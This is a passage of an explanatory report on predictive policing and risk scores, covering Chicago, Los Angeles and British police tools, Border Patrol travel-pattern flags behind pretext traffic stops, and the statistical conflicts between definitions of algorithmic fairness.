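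Heller and colleagues avoid calling the model fair, because correct averages can hide errors in how it ranks individuals, both within and between groups. If some Black neighbourhoods are more heavily policed than others, for example, two people facing the same danger may have very different records. The data also omit some people, so the model had a prediction for 78% of the Black men who were shot but for half or fewer of the victims in other groups. A programme that served only the 4,244 highest scorers would have reached almost no women.

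Of the 500 people ranked highest, 417 were not shot. The harm to those 417 depends on the response. If an outreach worker offers them a job and counselling, the programme spends money on people who needed it less, but they can refuse and are unlikely to be harmed. If officers stop and search them, the error harms them and may also harm their neighbours. The prediction also gives officers no reason to suspect them, because it estimates who will be shot. Heller and colleagues explicitly reject treating that as the risk of shooting someone else.

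Using the score to offer services also weakens the feedback loop. An offer of counselling produces no arrest record. A stop can, and arrests were among the model's most useful features, so police who used the score to choose whom to stop could raise those people's later scores. Without a person's own arrest history, the 4,244 people ranked highest would have included 432 victims instead of 486. When the score is used to offer services, the more serious error may be leaving someone out, as with the third of victims who had too little police contact to receive a prediction.

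The financial case for help is strong if the help works. Heller and colleagues value the harm from one shooting at $2.3 million, so the 83 shootings among the top 500 people cost about $191 million. Halving them would save about $95 million, or $190,900 for each of the 500 people, which is more than almost any social programme costs per person.

A related model selected men for READI Chicago, which offered them 18 months of paid work, behavioural therapy and other support. The organisers gave the police no information about these men. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI)* summarises an interim analysis that found no statistically significant effect on serious violence overall after 20 months. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues report much better results for men whom outreach workers had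 referred. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and they were victims of such crimes 43% less often.

Those gains were concentrated among men whom outreach workers had referred and who also had a high predicted risk. The men referred by the model alone responded less. Knowing who was in danger was evidently not enough to identify who would benefit from this programme, and the outreach workers knew things about the men that police records did not contain.

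### The chronic offender list in Los Angeles

Los Angeles used a hand-built point system whose weights anyone could check. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) sets out the original formula for the Chronic Offender Program, the part of Operation LASER that scored people:

- 5 points for gang membership
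- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for any earlier arrest with a handgun
- 5 points for any violent crime on the person's record
- 1 point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years

A gang member on parole with no violent crime on record could therefore reach 20 points through ten police contacts, the same total as someone who met all four of the other criteria. None of the documents the auditors received defined a quality contact. Department staff said it meant an encounter in which the officer's notes indicated that a gun was involved. In 2017 the department changed the rules to award five points for each arrest for a violent crime and each gun incident in the past two years.

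Each participating area had to keep at least 12 active names on its list. The points ranked people only within their own area, so the twelfth person in a quiet area could pose much less danger than the thirteenth in a violent one. Analysts chose whose records to score, and the auditors found that the analysts' practices differed considerably between areas. According to Techdirt's *LAPD Watchdog Says Department's Data-Based Policing Is Producing Nothing But Wasted Time*, Smith, the inspector general, found that 44% of the chronic offenders had at most one arrest for a violent crime.

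The bulletins warned officers that a listing did not by itself justify a stop or an arrest, but it is unclear how well that warning worked. Most listed people had few or no recorded contacts with police, and officers often reported looking for someone without success. The database contained arrests and stops, but auditors usually could not connect them to the programme. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General therefore had no sound way to estimate the programme's overall effect on crime or on the people listed. After residents raised concerns at a public meeting in July 2018, the department told its areas to stop entering names.

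### A randomised trial of crime maps

The strongest test of what officers do with a prediction also comes from Los Angeles, but it used predictions about places. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A human analyst and an algorithm each drew a map, and officers received one of the two at random, without knowing which it was. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later compared arrests on days when officers used the analyst's map with arrests on days when they used the algorithm's.

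Brantingham and colleagues found that the shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise on the algorithm's days, but officers made about twice as many arrests inside its boxes as inside the analysts' boxes. The researchers attribute this to better targeting, because the algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime. The table shows arrests as a percentage of reported crimes in the boxes.

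| Division | Days with analyst's map / algorithm's map | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 / 62 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 82 / 70 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 117 / 117 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant, and there officers made fewer arrests per crime with the algorithm.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with the algorithm's did not greatly change the racial mix of arrests. It cannot establish that the mix was fair, because the comparison would still show no difference if both maps sent officers disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods, or if officers arrested minority residents on weaker evidence whichever map they held. Brantingham and colleagues say their analysis gives no guidance on whether the arrests themselves were biased. The comparison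 may also have missed a difference too small to be statistically significant.

The trial had no data on stops or searches, and arrests are a small part of police work. Los Angeles officers have about 1.5 million contacts with the public each year, and only 1.6% end in an arrest. Brantingham and colleagues think it improbable that stops rose while arrests did not. But most stops in New York found no evidence of a crime, and if Los Angeles was similar, many extra stops could have added very few arrests.

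The result does not contradict the Oakland simulation, which used drug arrests. The Los Angeles algorithm used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report themselves. Brantingham and colleagues warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system instead uses arrests or personal information, both of which are common in suspicion scores.

The trial's evidence on crime is weaker than the algorithm's developers suggested. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports that, at an average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts'. Brantingham and colleagues describe this early in their paper as double the crime prevented, but later acknowledge that the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. The R Street Institute's *What Works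 in American Policing Part 6* points out that some of the trial's researchers had a financial stake in the company PredPol.

Other trials gave mixed results. In Shreveport, Louisiana, predictive patrols reduced property crime no more than ordinary crime mapping did. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe (2020) found a reduction only where officers patrolled the predicted areas in marked cars, but those areas were small and had too little crime for a precise estimate.

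### Scores and databases in Britain

Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool sorted people in police custody by their risk of reoffending over the next two years. Durham built it with researchers at the University of Cambridge, using the force's own custody records. People it rated moderate-risk could join Checkpoint, a programme that let them avoid prosecution by completing a plan to address the causes of their offending. People it wrongly rated high-risk lost that chance. The designers deliberately made such errors more likely because they considered it worse to underestimate a dangerous person. Early versions also used part of the person's postcode, a possible proxy for race and poverty. Durham has since stopped using the tool.

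In 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Metropolitan Police's use of its Gangs Matrix had seriously breached data protection law. The matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people removed from the matrix, so police continued to monitor them. The force also shared personal details too widely with other bodies and had not properly assessed the matrix's effect on equality, although most people on it were young Black men. The regulator examined how the force handled data, so its findings do not show whether high scorers were more violent. The force later largely dismantled the matrix because of its racist impacts, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*.

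The Metropolitan Police in London still scores people with its Violence Harm Assessment, which, according to Amnesty International UK, uses intelligence reports and information about suspects and can include someone who has never committed an offence. In its February 2025 report *Automated Racism*, Amnesty counted at least 33 British police forces that had used predictive systems. Thirty-two had used tools that rank places and 11 had used tools that assess individuals, so ten had used both. The count includes past use, so it does not show how many systems were running in 2025.

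Amnesty argues that these tools cause racial profiling and should be banned. Some of its evidence is hard to interpret. In the London borough of Lambeth, police stopped Black people at more than four times the rate of White people during a period when predictions influenced patrols. Judging how much the predictions contributed would require figures for comparable areas without such patrols. Amnesty also reports that a West Midlands tool for predicting violent crime was wrong eight times out of ten. Whether that is poor depends on how common such crime was. If it occurred in only 1% of the places and times the tool considered, a 20% hit rate would be much better than chance.

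The National Police Chiefs' Council told Computer Weekly that forces use data to concentrate limited resources where the public reports the most crime, and that visible patrols deter violence. It acknowledged the harm that stop and search can do, "particularly on black people", and pointed to a national plan under which forces must explain or reform racial disparities. These arguments apply more directly to patrols in particular places than to scoring individuals. The Home Office did not respond on the record.

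The Ministry of Justice has studied whether data could predict who will commit murder. The campaign group Statewatch obtained documents about the Homicide Prediction Project through freedom of information requests and published its findings in April 2025. It said the plans included sharing data on victims and people with no conviction, as well as details of mental health, addiction and self-harm. Officials replied that the project was only for research, used data only on people with at least one conviction, and was meant to improve existing assessments of people on probation. The ministry had by then renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment". If the project is only for research, police officers do not act on its results, so it has no operational effect to audit.

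### What auditors could not obtain

A police agency may not have a copy of the model it uses. Chicago's police sent data without names to the Illinois Institute of Technology, received scores in return and matched the scores to people. When they decided to close the programme, they had still not received the algorithm from the institute. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* (2017) put a version of the data online but left out some of the people who had a score.

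Models can also change faster than evaluators can publish. Chicago's police announced that they were using version 5 of their model on the day RAND published its study of version 1, and nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department could therefore dismiss the only published results as out of date, even though it had no better ones.

An auditor who has a system's code still needs to know what officers did because of a score. Los Angeles police recorded stops of chronic offenders but usually not the reason for them. In Britain, a representative of the 4Front Project, a youth organisation, told Amnesty International UK that officers had stopped some of its members and said they were on a database, without saying which one. People who do not know what list they are on can hardly challenge their entry or help an auditor trace its effects.

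Auditors have the most trouble finding out what happened to people whom a system did not flag. Heller and colleagues could count the shooting victims their model missed because Chicago's police record nearly every victim, whether or not they have a score. No comparable record exists of drivers who carried drugs past a camera unnoticed, so an auditor of a camera system that flags drivers can calculate its hit rate but not the share of smugglers it catches.

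## Case reports and court records of people stopped because of a flag

An auditor often can't tell which traffic stops began with a flag, because the police report gives another reason. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few drivers who sued, faced charges or spoke to reporters. Their cases show how a travel pattern leads to a roadside search and how the flag stays hidden, but they provide no reliable hit rate and very little information about race.

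### The stop of Alek Schott

In March 2022 Alek Schott, who sells oilfield supplies, drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, spent the night at a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, and returned the next day. Court records described in Tau and Burke's Associated Press investigation show that federal agents knew about the hotel, and knew that Schott had met a female colleague there in the morning before the two drove to a business meeting. The Border Patrol asked sheriff's deputies in Bexar County, which includes San Antonio, to stop him. Stanley instead traces the alert to a federal fusion centre, an office where agencies pool intelligence.

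It is unclear whether software or a person first singled Schott out. The magazine Reason reports that AI-powered plate readers flagged his driving as abnormal. Tau and Burke write that agents "observed" the trip. The deputy who stopped him testified that federal agents watch travel patterns through plate scans and other surveillance technology.

That deputy, Joel Babb, pulled Schott over on 16 March for allegedly drifting out of his lane. Reason's account of what followed is based mainly on Schott's legal complaint. Babb had Schott sit in the patrol car while he prepared a warning and asked him about his job, his home and the purpose of his trip. After ten minutes, Babb said he did not write traffic tickets and that his unit looked for drug and human smuggling. Schott refused to let him search the truck, so Babb called for a drug dog. A dog's alert can give police probable cause to search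 a car without the driver's consent.

Body camera footage shows the dog's handler, reflected in the side of the truck, gesturing upwards. The dog jumped and put its paws on the truck, and the handler recorded an alert, which Reason calls faked. Officers searched the truck for 40 minutes while Schott sat in the back of a police car, but they found nothing.

Schott's dashcam footage showed that he had not drifted out of his lane, and according to Stanley the officer later admitted that the claim was false. Schott complained to the sheriff's internal affairs department, which, according to his lawsuit, told him to sue if he didn't like how the office did its business. He sued with the help of the Institute for Justice (2023), a non-profit law firm that took the case as part of its project on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures.

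### What the jury decided

On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable. According to Putman (2026), in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation Babb had claimed as the reason for the stop never happened, and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. US law holds a county liable for a deputy's constitutional violation only if the county's own policy or custom caused it.

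The jury found against the county, not the Border Patrol, and did not rule on the algorithm. Its verdict leaves open whether travel-pattern flags are accurate, whether they treat groups differently and whether police may lawfully use them. The Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) and Reason's headline go further and describe the programme as struck down. A jury can hold a county liable for what its deputies did, but only a judge could order the practice to end.

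Schott's dashcam was crucial. If he had drifted over the line even once, Babb would have had a genuine violation to cite, and US courts generally accept a stop for one whatever the officer's real motive. Few drivers obey every rule for a whole journey, and Babb said in his deposition that under the Texas Traffic Code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

### The Border Patrol's travel-pattern programme

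The programme that Tau and Burke described in November 2025 began about a decade earlier as a way to fight smuggling near the border. A 2017 policy document said that the agency might hide plate readers along a smuggling route for a set period, then remove them, but some have become permanent. The agency has disguised readers as traffic barrels and placed them well inside the country, including around Detroit and at a site near Phoenix more than 120 miles from Mexico. It can also search a national network run by the Drug Enforcement Administration and has had access to private companies' readers.

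The agency uses stored scans to work out the usual movements of vehicles, which it calls "patterns of life", and looks for journeys that depart from them. It has looked for drivers who take back roads, use rental cars, make short border trips or seem to be avoiding official checkpoints. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route. Without those definitions, nobody outside the agency can estimate how many ordinary journeys would meet them.

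The tips that reach local police can be based on very little evidence. Tau and Burke obtained more than 70 pages of group chats from June and July 2025 in which Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies discussed vehicles. Some of their suspicions were based on little more than a quick trip to the border region and back. The participants could tell whether a car was a rental and whether its driver worked for a ride-hailing service. They also shared the home addresses and social media profiles of people they had stopped.

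Gaps in the camera network can also create suspicion. Grace Knowles, a young woman from Virginia, told Stanley that an officer stopped her in September 2025 as she drove from New Orleans towards Florida, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. He then said that he worked for the FBI, that her travel patterns looked suspicious and that he had thought she was lying about New Orleans because his system showed no scans of her car there. A pamphlet from a whiskey museum reassured him. Stanley guesses that the stop may have been part of the Border Patrol's programme, and the account is Knowles's alone. If it is accurate, the officer took the lack of scans as evidence that she had not been in New Orleans.

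Police can also arrest a flagged driver after a search finds no contraband. In February 2025 Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving a pickup and trailer from South Carolina to the border city of Brownsville for a company that carries belongings to families in Mexico. A police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped him for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had requested the stop and said the truck might contain contraband. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, which found none, but he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. The officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organised criminal activity.

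His supervisor said the money came from customers in Latino communities who usually paid in cash. The search found no contraband, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges. They eventually dropped their attempt to keep the cash, truck and trailer. The company's owner estimates he spent $20,000 on legal fees. If the Border Patrol counted arrests as successes, it would still have counted this stop as one.

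The Border Patrol's parent agency, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), told Tau and Burke that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. It said that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and constitutional protections govern their use, and that it could not describe specific operations for national security reasons. It also noted that the Border Patrol may legally operate anywhere in the United States. Outsiders cannot use this reply to check how often the agency's flags are right.

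### Financial flags

The Border Patrol also looks for suspicious patterns in people's finances. Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, revealed its Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. He identified one in the Spokane Sector, on the Canadian border, and another in the Laredo Sector, on the Mexican border. The teams analyse financial activity and other data, then pass tips to local police about people who aren't suspected of a specific crime.

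Cox describes how Sergeant James Beck of the Montana Highway Patrol stopped Kyle Olson one night in May because a tinted cover and a luggage holder partly hid his number plate. "Just so you know, that's our reason for stopping you," Beck told him. Olson told Cox he worked on a licensed cannabis farm in California and was driving across Montana to take some of its product home to Wisconsin. The officers had his blood tested and charged him with driving under the influence. Olson said the authorities later added a charge of possessing drugs with intent to distribute.

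Olson learned about the flag only during discovery, the stage of a court case in which each side must hand over evidence. The papers included a statement by a Border Patrol agent on the Spokane team. The agent wrote that he reviewed financial activity in law enforcement databases as part of his work, and he explained how the Border Patrol had prompted the stop.

Unlike the searches of Schott and Gutierrez Lugo, this one found drugs. The flag may have detected a real sign of trafficking, or just ordinary purchases on a long drive by someone who happened to be carrying cannabis. To tell which, an auditor would need to know how many other people had similar finances, how many of them the police stopped and what those stops found.

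### Flock's pattern detection

Companies now offer local police similar tools. Stanley noticed in July 2025 that Flock Safety was advertising algorithms that could alert police to suspicious travel patterns and show which vehicles often appeared together. The second feature can bring people with unremarkable journeys to police attention because they share a car park or a commute with someone the police are watching.

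Reason's *Was It a Coincidental Traffic Stop or AI-Powered Surveillance?* (2026) quotes a Flock spokesperson as saying that the company does "not engage in predictive policing". The spokesperson said that Flock's readers send alerts about vehicles already linked to crimes or missing people, and that police use them to investigate reported crimes. The company may define "predictive policing" more narrowly than its critics do. But an alert about a suspicious route does not fit the spokesperson's description, because it can arrive before anyone has reported a crime.

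The Border Patrol could also, for a time, search at least 1,600 Flock readers in 22 states. Flock told Tau and Burke that it had paused its pilot programmes with CBP and another federal agency "for now". Federal agents flagged Schott and Olson, so their cases are not evidence of how well Flock's own pattern detection works.

Flock's spokesperson also said that every search requires the officer to enter a type of offence and leaves a full record for auditors. A case in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, shows that an officer can enter a reason without evidence for it. According to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026), Deputy Freddie Alaniz began following a car and looked up its plate in Flock's database. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. Judge Sara Hill found that all he knew at the time was that the car had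 a California plate, and she excluded the evidence from the car. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) adds that the car was a rental.

No algorithm had flagged that driver's travel pattern, and the deputy made the choice himself. But the log connected the search with a traffic violation, and an auditor would have learned otherwise only because a defendant challenged the search in court.

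### How a pretext stop hides the flag

Officers have several names for a stop that conceals a federal tip, including "whisper", "intel" and "wall" stops. The concealment begins with the police report. Babb testified that he usually wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge", which acknowledges a tip from another agency without revealing what it was. Other officers mention only the traffic violation. If the report mentions only an obstructed plate, the defence lawyer has no reason to ask about an algorithm. The judge then decides whether the plate was obstructed, and may uphold the stop without learning that a flag existed.

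Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Cox that the Border Patrol appeared to be using "parallel construction". The term means building a second, lawful-looking account of how police came to suspect someone, to keep the first out of court. If judges never see the flag, they cannot decide whether it amounts to reasonable suspicion.

Communications outside official files make the flag even harder to find. Babb had deleted his WhatsApp chat with federal agents, and Schott's lawyers recovered only some of the messages. One participant in the chats that Tau and Burke obtained had turned on automatic deletion. CBP staff and lawyers also told local governments in Arizona and Texas to withhold records that the reporters had requested under state law.

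Even an officer who testifies openly may not be able to explain a lead. An officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) testified that he did not know what data was used to produce a lead from ELITE, a software tool the agency uses. An officer who knows only that the software produced a lead cannot state the specific facts that reasonable suspicion requires.

Plate records don't show whether a flag led to the stop, either. In November 2024, deputies in Seward County, Nebraska, stopped the filmmaker Seth Ferranti, who had served 21 years in prison for distributing LSD. They said his pickup had wobbled onto the shoulder and that they smelled cannabis. They found more than 400 pounds of it. At trial, his lawyers produced a report from Motorola Solutions, another supplier of plate readers, showing that police had tracked the truck repeatedly, including on the day of the arrest. Ferranti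 believes an AI system flagged him because of his criminal record.

Joshua Windham, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice who campaigns against warrantless plate tracking, examined the report for Reason. He said the report was consistent with an officer looking up the truck or with an alert from a list of wanted vehicles, but it was hard to tell whether a prediction had prompted the stop. Neither Motorola nor the sheriff's office answered the magazine's questions. The court rejected the argument that the surveillance was unconstitutional, and Ferranti received a sentence of up to two and a half years.

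Pretext stops also affect research on police judgement, because a database of traffic stops would list Schott's as a lane violation and Gutierrez Lugo's as speeding. Researchers who use these records to measure officers' own judgement may therefore be measuring a mixture of officers' choices and hidden flags that they can't separate.

CBP told Texas officials that releasing the records would let people spot weaknesses in policing and avoid detection. A smuggler who knew that overnight trips attracted attention could, for example, stay for three nights. This risk is a reason to withhold camera locations and the exact rules, but a much weaker reason to withhold yearly totals of flags, stops and seizures, from which a smuggler would learn almost nothing about how to avoid a flag.

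### Why the cases give no hit rate

After the search of Schott's truck found nothing, Babb told him that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers treat this as an admission that the department's searches usually find nothing. Taken literally, it implies a hit rate of about 10%, slightly below the 11% to 18% for police searches of drivers in the six cities of the Open Policing Project. But Babb was reassuring a driver, not reporting a statistic, and he did not separate searches that began with a flag from the others.

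Even a complete collection of court files would overstate how often flags are correct. Suppose flags lead to 1,000 stops and officers find contraband in 50 of them, a hit rate of 5%. Prosecutors charge all 50 drivers, and two of the 950 innocent drivers sue. The courts then have 52 cases, and the flag looks correct in 50 of them, or 96%. News stories can mislead in the opposite direction, because reporters and campaigning lawyers look for innocent people. Schott suspects that for each person like him, a thousand others go home frustrated. Nobody can test that estimate, because drivers whom police release have little reason to suspect that a flag was involved.

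A few cases are enough to show that the system can send police after an innocent business traveller and that local officers may not stop the mistake. Because of the same selection, these cases cannot show how common such mistakes are, though most flags on ordinary traffic would probably be wrong because smuggling is rare.

### Travel and cash as possible proxies

No published data on the Border Patrol's programme give the race or ethnicity of the drivers it flags, so the argument that its criteria act as proxies for race or ethnicity is an inference. The argument is strongest for short border trips and cash. People with relatives or customers in Mexico have ordinary reasons to visit the border often, and many of them are Latino. Gutierrez Lugo's case connects cash to ethnicity directly, because his company served Latino communities where people were used to paying in cash. It is unclear which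 groups a rule about rental cars would affect most, because tourists, business travellers and people without a reliable car all use them.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100,000 drivers each include 10 smugglers, all of whom make short border trips. In the first group, 10% of drivers make such trips, mostly to see family, compared with 2% in the second. A rule that flags every driver who makes a short trip would flag 10,000 people in the first group and 2,000 in the second. Its hit rate would be 0.1% in the first group and 0.5% in the second, although both groups smuggle at the same rate and the rule does not use ethnicity.

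The rule would be less unfair if the software could distinguish smugglers' trips from family visits, for example by unusual routes or detours around checkpoints. The Border Patrol discloses too little about its algorithm for anyone to judge whether it does this. The chats suggest that the people acting on the flags do not always distinguish between the two.

Other criteria attach suspicion to a whole place. Stanley describes a man whom police targeted in April 2025 because he often drove between Wisconsin, where he lived, and Michigan, which officers called "a known source State for Marijuana as it is legal there". The detectives in the 1992 Milwaukee stop had reasoned the same way about California. Some people do buy cannabis in Michigan and take it home, but people with jobs or relatives on both sides of the state line routinely make the same trip.

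CBP could test whether its reasons for flagging drivers act as proxies for ethnicity, using records it may already hold. For every stop it requests, it would need the reason for the flag, the result of the search and the driver's ethnicity, which some local police already record at traffic stops. It could then use the outcome test to compare hit rates for Latino and other drivers flagged for short border trips.

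## Statistical corrections: what can be proved and what happened when one was tried

An agency that found its score treating groups unequally could try to correct it statistically, but when two groups have different recorded crime rates, no imperfect score can meet three common definitions of fairness at once. A correction can also fail in practice, as Amsterdam found when it corrected a model for screening welfare applications and then tried it on real applicants.

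### Four ways to correct a score

Removing race and its proxies changes the model's inputs. Deleting race alone leaves many proxies behind, as the tests on redacted police reports showed. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that legitimate features with no connection to race are hard to find.

Removing a proxy such as neighbourhood can make a score better at predicting real offending, even if it becomes worse at predicting arrests. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes an argument for this by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where police patrol heavily and the other where they seldom go. The second person probably committed more offences for each arrest and may be more likely to offend again. But a model trained on arrests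 will use the neighbourhood to rate the first person higher, because police are more likely to arrest that person again.

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts when the model learns. Suppose an agency has 100 past investigations of group A, of which 60 found a problem, and 100 of group B, of which 40 did. The designer can weight A's problem cases by 0.83 and its clean cases by 1.25, and do the reverse for B. Each group then counts as 50 problem cases and 50 clean ones, so group membership alone no longer helps the model predict whether an investigation found a problem. The urn-model remedy, which gives less weight to problems found in heavily policed groups, works similarly. Reweighting removes the gap between the groups whether it came from biased checking or from a real difference.

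Group-specific thresholds change the score at which action is triggered, without changing how the score is calculated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a court that detains White defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. The court must know each person's race and treat people with the same score differently because of it. A camera system that flags cars usually has no record of the driver's race, so it could not apply such a rule directly.

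Replacing the label changes what the model is trained to predict. The Chicago model that predicted shooting victims used gunshot injuries as its label instead of arrests for shootings. An agency looking for smugglers could search a random sample of cars and train a model on what it found. Since every car would have the same chance of being searched, the results would not depend on whom officers already suspected. This correction adds new information about who offends, while the other three rearrange or discard information the agency already has.

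### The COMPAS dispute

A dispute over COMPAS, the American court score, made these choices widely known. For *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica journalists Angwin, Larson and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. According to Huq's summary of their analysis, it had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of White defendants who did not reoffend.

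Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the score was calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same in the Broward County data. Among defendants who scored seven out of ten, police later rearrested 60% of White defendants and 61% of Black defendants.

Both sets of figures can be right because they start from different groups of people. ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had received a high score, while Northpointe counted how many of the people with a given score reoffended. The first figure matters to a defendant who would never reoffend, and the second to a judge who needs to know what a score of seven means.

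### Why the definitions conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova examined the conflict in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). A simple formula connects the quantities involved:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of innocent people whom the score flags.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group who offend.
- PPV, or positive predictive value, is the hit rate, the share of flags that are right.
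- TPR is the true positive rate, the share of offenders whom the score flags.

The formula can be derived by counting people. Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B offend, and that in both groups the score flags 60% of offenders and half of the people it flags are offenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 200 | 100 |
| Offenders flagged | 120 | 60 |
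| Innocent people flagged | 120 | 60 |
| All innocent people | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

An innocent member of A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. To lower A's false positive rate to B's 6.7%, the agency could flag only 53 innocent members of A. If it still caught 120 offenders there, its hit rate in A would rise to 69%, and a flag would no longer be equally reliable in both groups. If it kept the hit rate at 50%, it would catch only 53 of A's 200 offenders. The agency could also equalise the false positive rates by flagging 135 innocent members of B instead of 60, but that would not help anyone in A.

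Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Innocent people have the same average score in both groups.
- Offenders have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The same two groups show why. If the score is calibrated, the predicted probabilities in A must add up to 200, because 200 of its members offend. If offenders in both groups average 50%, A's 200 offenders account for 100 of that total, and its 800 innocent members account for the other 100, an average of 12.5%. In B, the probabilities add up to 100 and the offenders account for 50, which leaves 50 among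 900 innocent people, an average of 5.6%. The two innocent averages would be equal only if every offender scored 100%, which would leave nothing for innocent people in either group.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. The theorem applies to people as well as software, so replacing a score with officers' judgement would not avoid this limit.

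Equal base rates do not guarantee equal false positive rates either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues constructed two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at very high risk. A single threshold flagged more innocent people in that group. For this reason, they regard false positive rates as a poor test of fairness. This problem, called infra-marginality, also affects fairness tests of police searches.

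The theorem does not determine which condition an agency should give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. Huq thinks the usual measures leave out what matters most. He proposes judging a criminal justice algorithm by the net burden it places on a racial minority over time, including its effect on racial inequality. Net burden would include harms that error rates leave out, such as the effect of a parent's imprisonment on children, but it would be much harder to measure.

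### How a calibrated score can still be unjust

The base rates in these proofs are rates of the recorded outcome. If the records are biased, a score can be perfectly calibrated to them and still result in a harsher standard for one group.

In the earlier two-group example, police detected 30% of offenders in group A and 15% of those in group B. If offenders within each group are equally likely to be detected, a 3% chance of a recorded offence means a 10% chance of actually offending for a member of A and a 20% chance for a member of B. Applying the same 3% threshold to both groups therefore flags members of A at half the real risk required to flag members of B.

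A calibrated score can discriminate even when the label is accurate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every White defendant. One in five defendants of each race reoffends, and the official detains anyone with a risk above 30%. He uses prior arrests and other facts to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores those facts for White defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and he applies the same threshold to everyone, yet he detains only Black defendants.

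A police score could do this without malice. If an agency had detailed records on one group and thin records on another, its scores would vary widely for the first group and stay close to the average for the second. Only people in the first group might then reach a high threshold. An auditor could find the problem by checking how well the score separates offenders from others in each group, as well as whether it is calibrated.

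### The dispute over what fairness costs

Corbett-Davies and colleagues tried to measure what courts would lose by equalizing detention rates or error rates between groups. They proved that, if the risk estimates are right, a court prevents the most violent crime for a given number of detentions by applying the same risk threshold to everyone. Equal detention rates or equal false positive rates generally require a different threshold for each group.

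They then tested several rules on 3,377 Black and White defendants from Broward County, each of which would have detained 30% of them. A single threshold for all defendants would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. It would have detained 32% of the Black defendants and 14% of the White defendants whom police did not arrest for a violent crime in the following two years. The table shows what changed when the researchers imposed different forms of equality.

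| Equality required between Black and White defendants | Share of detainees whom the single threshold would have released | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increase in violent crime is an estimate from past records. It counts a crime only if police made an arrest, and it leaves out any long-term effects of detaining more people from one group.

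The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone and the information systems researcher Warut Khern-am-nuai challenged this way of counting in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They argue that if police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a correction that makes a score worse at predicting arrests may make it better, or no worse, at predicting crime.

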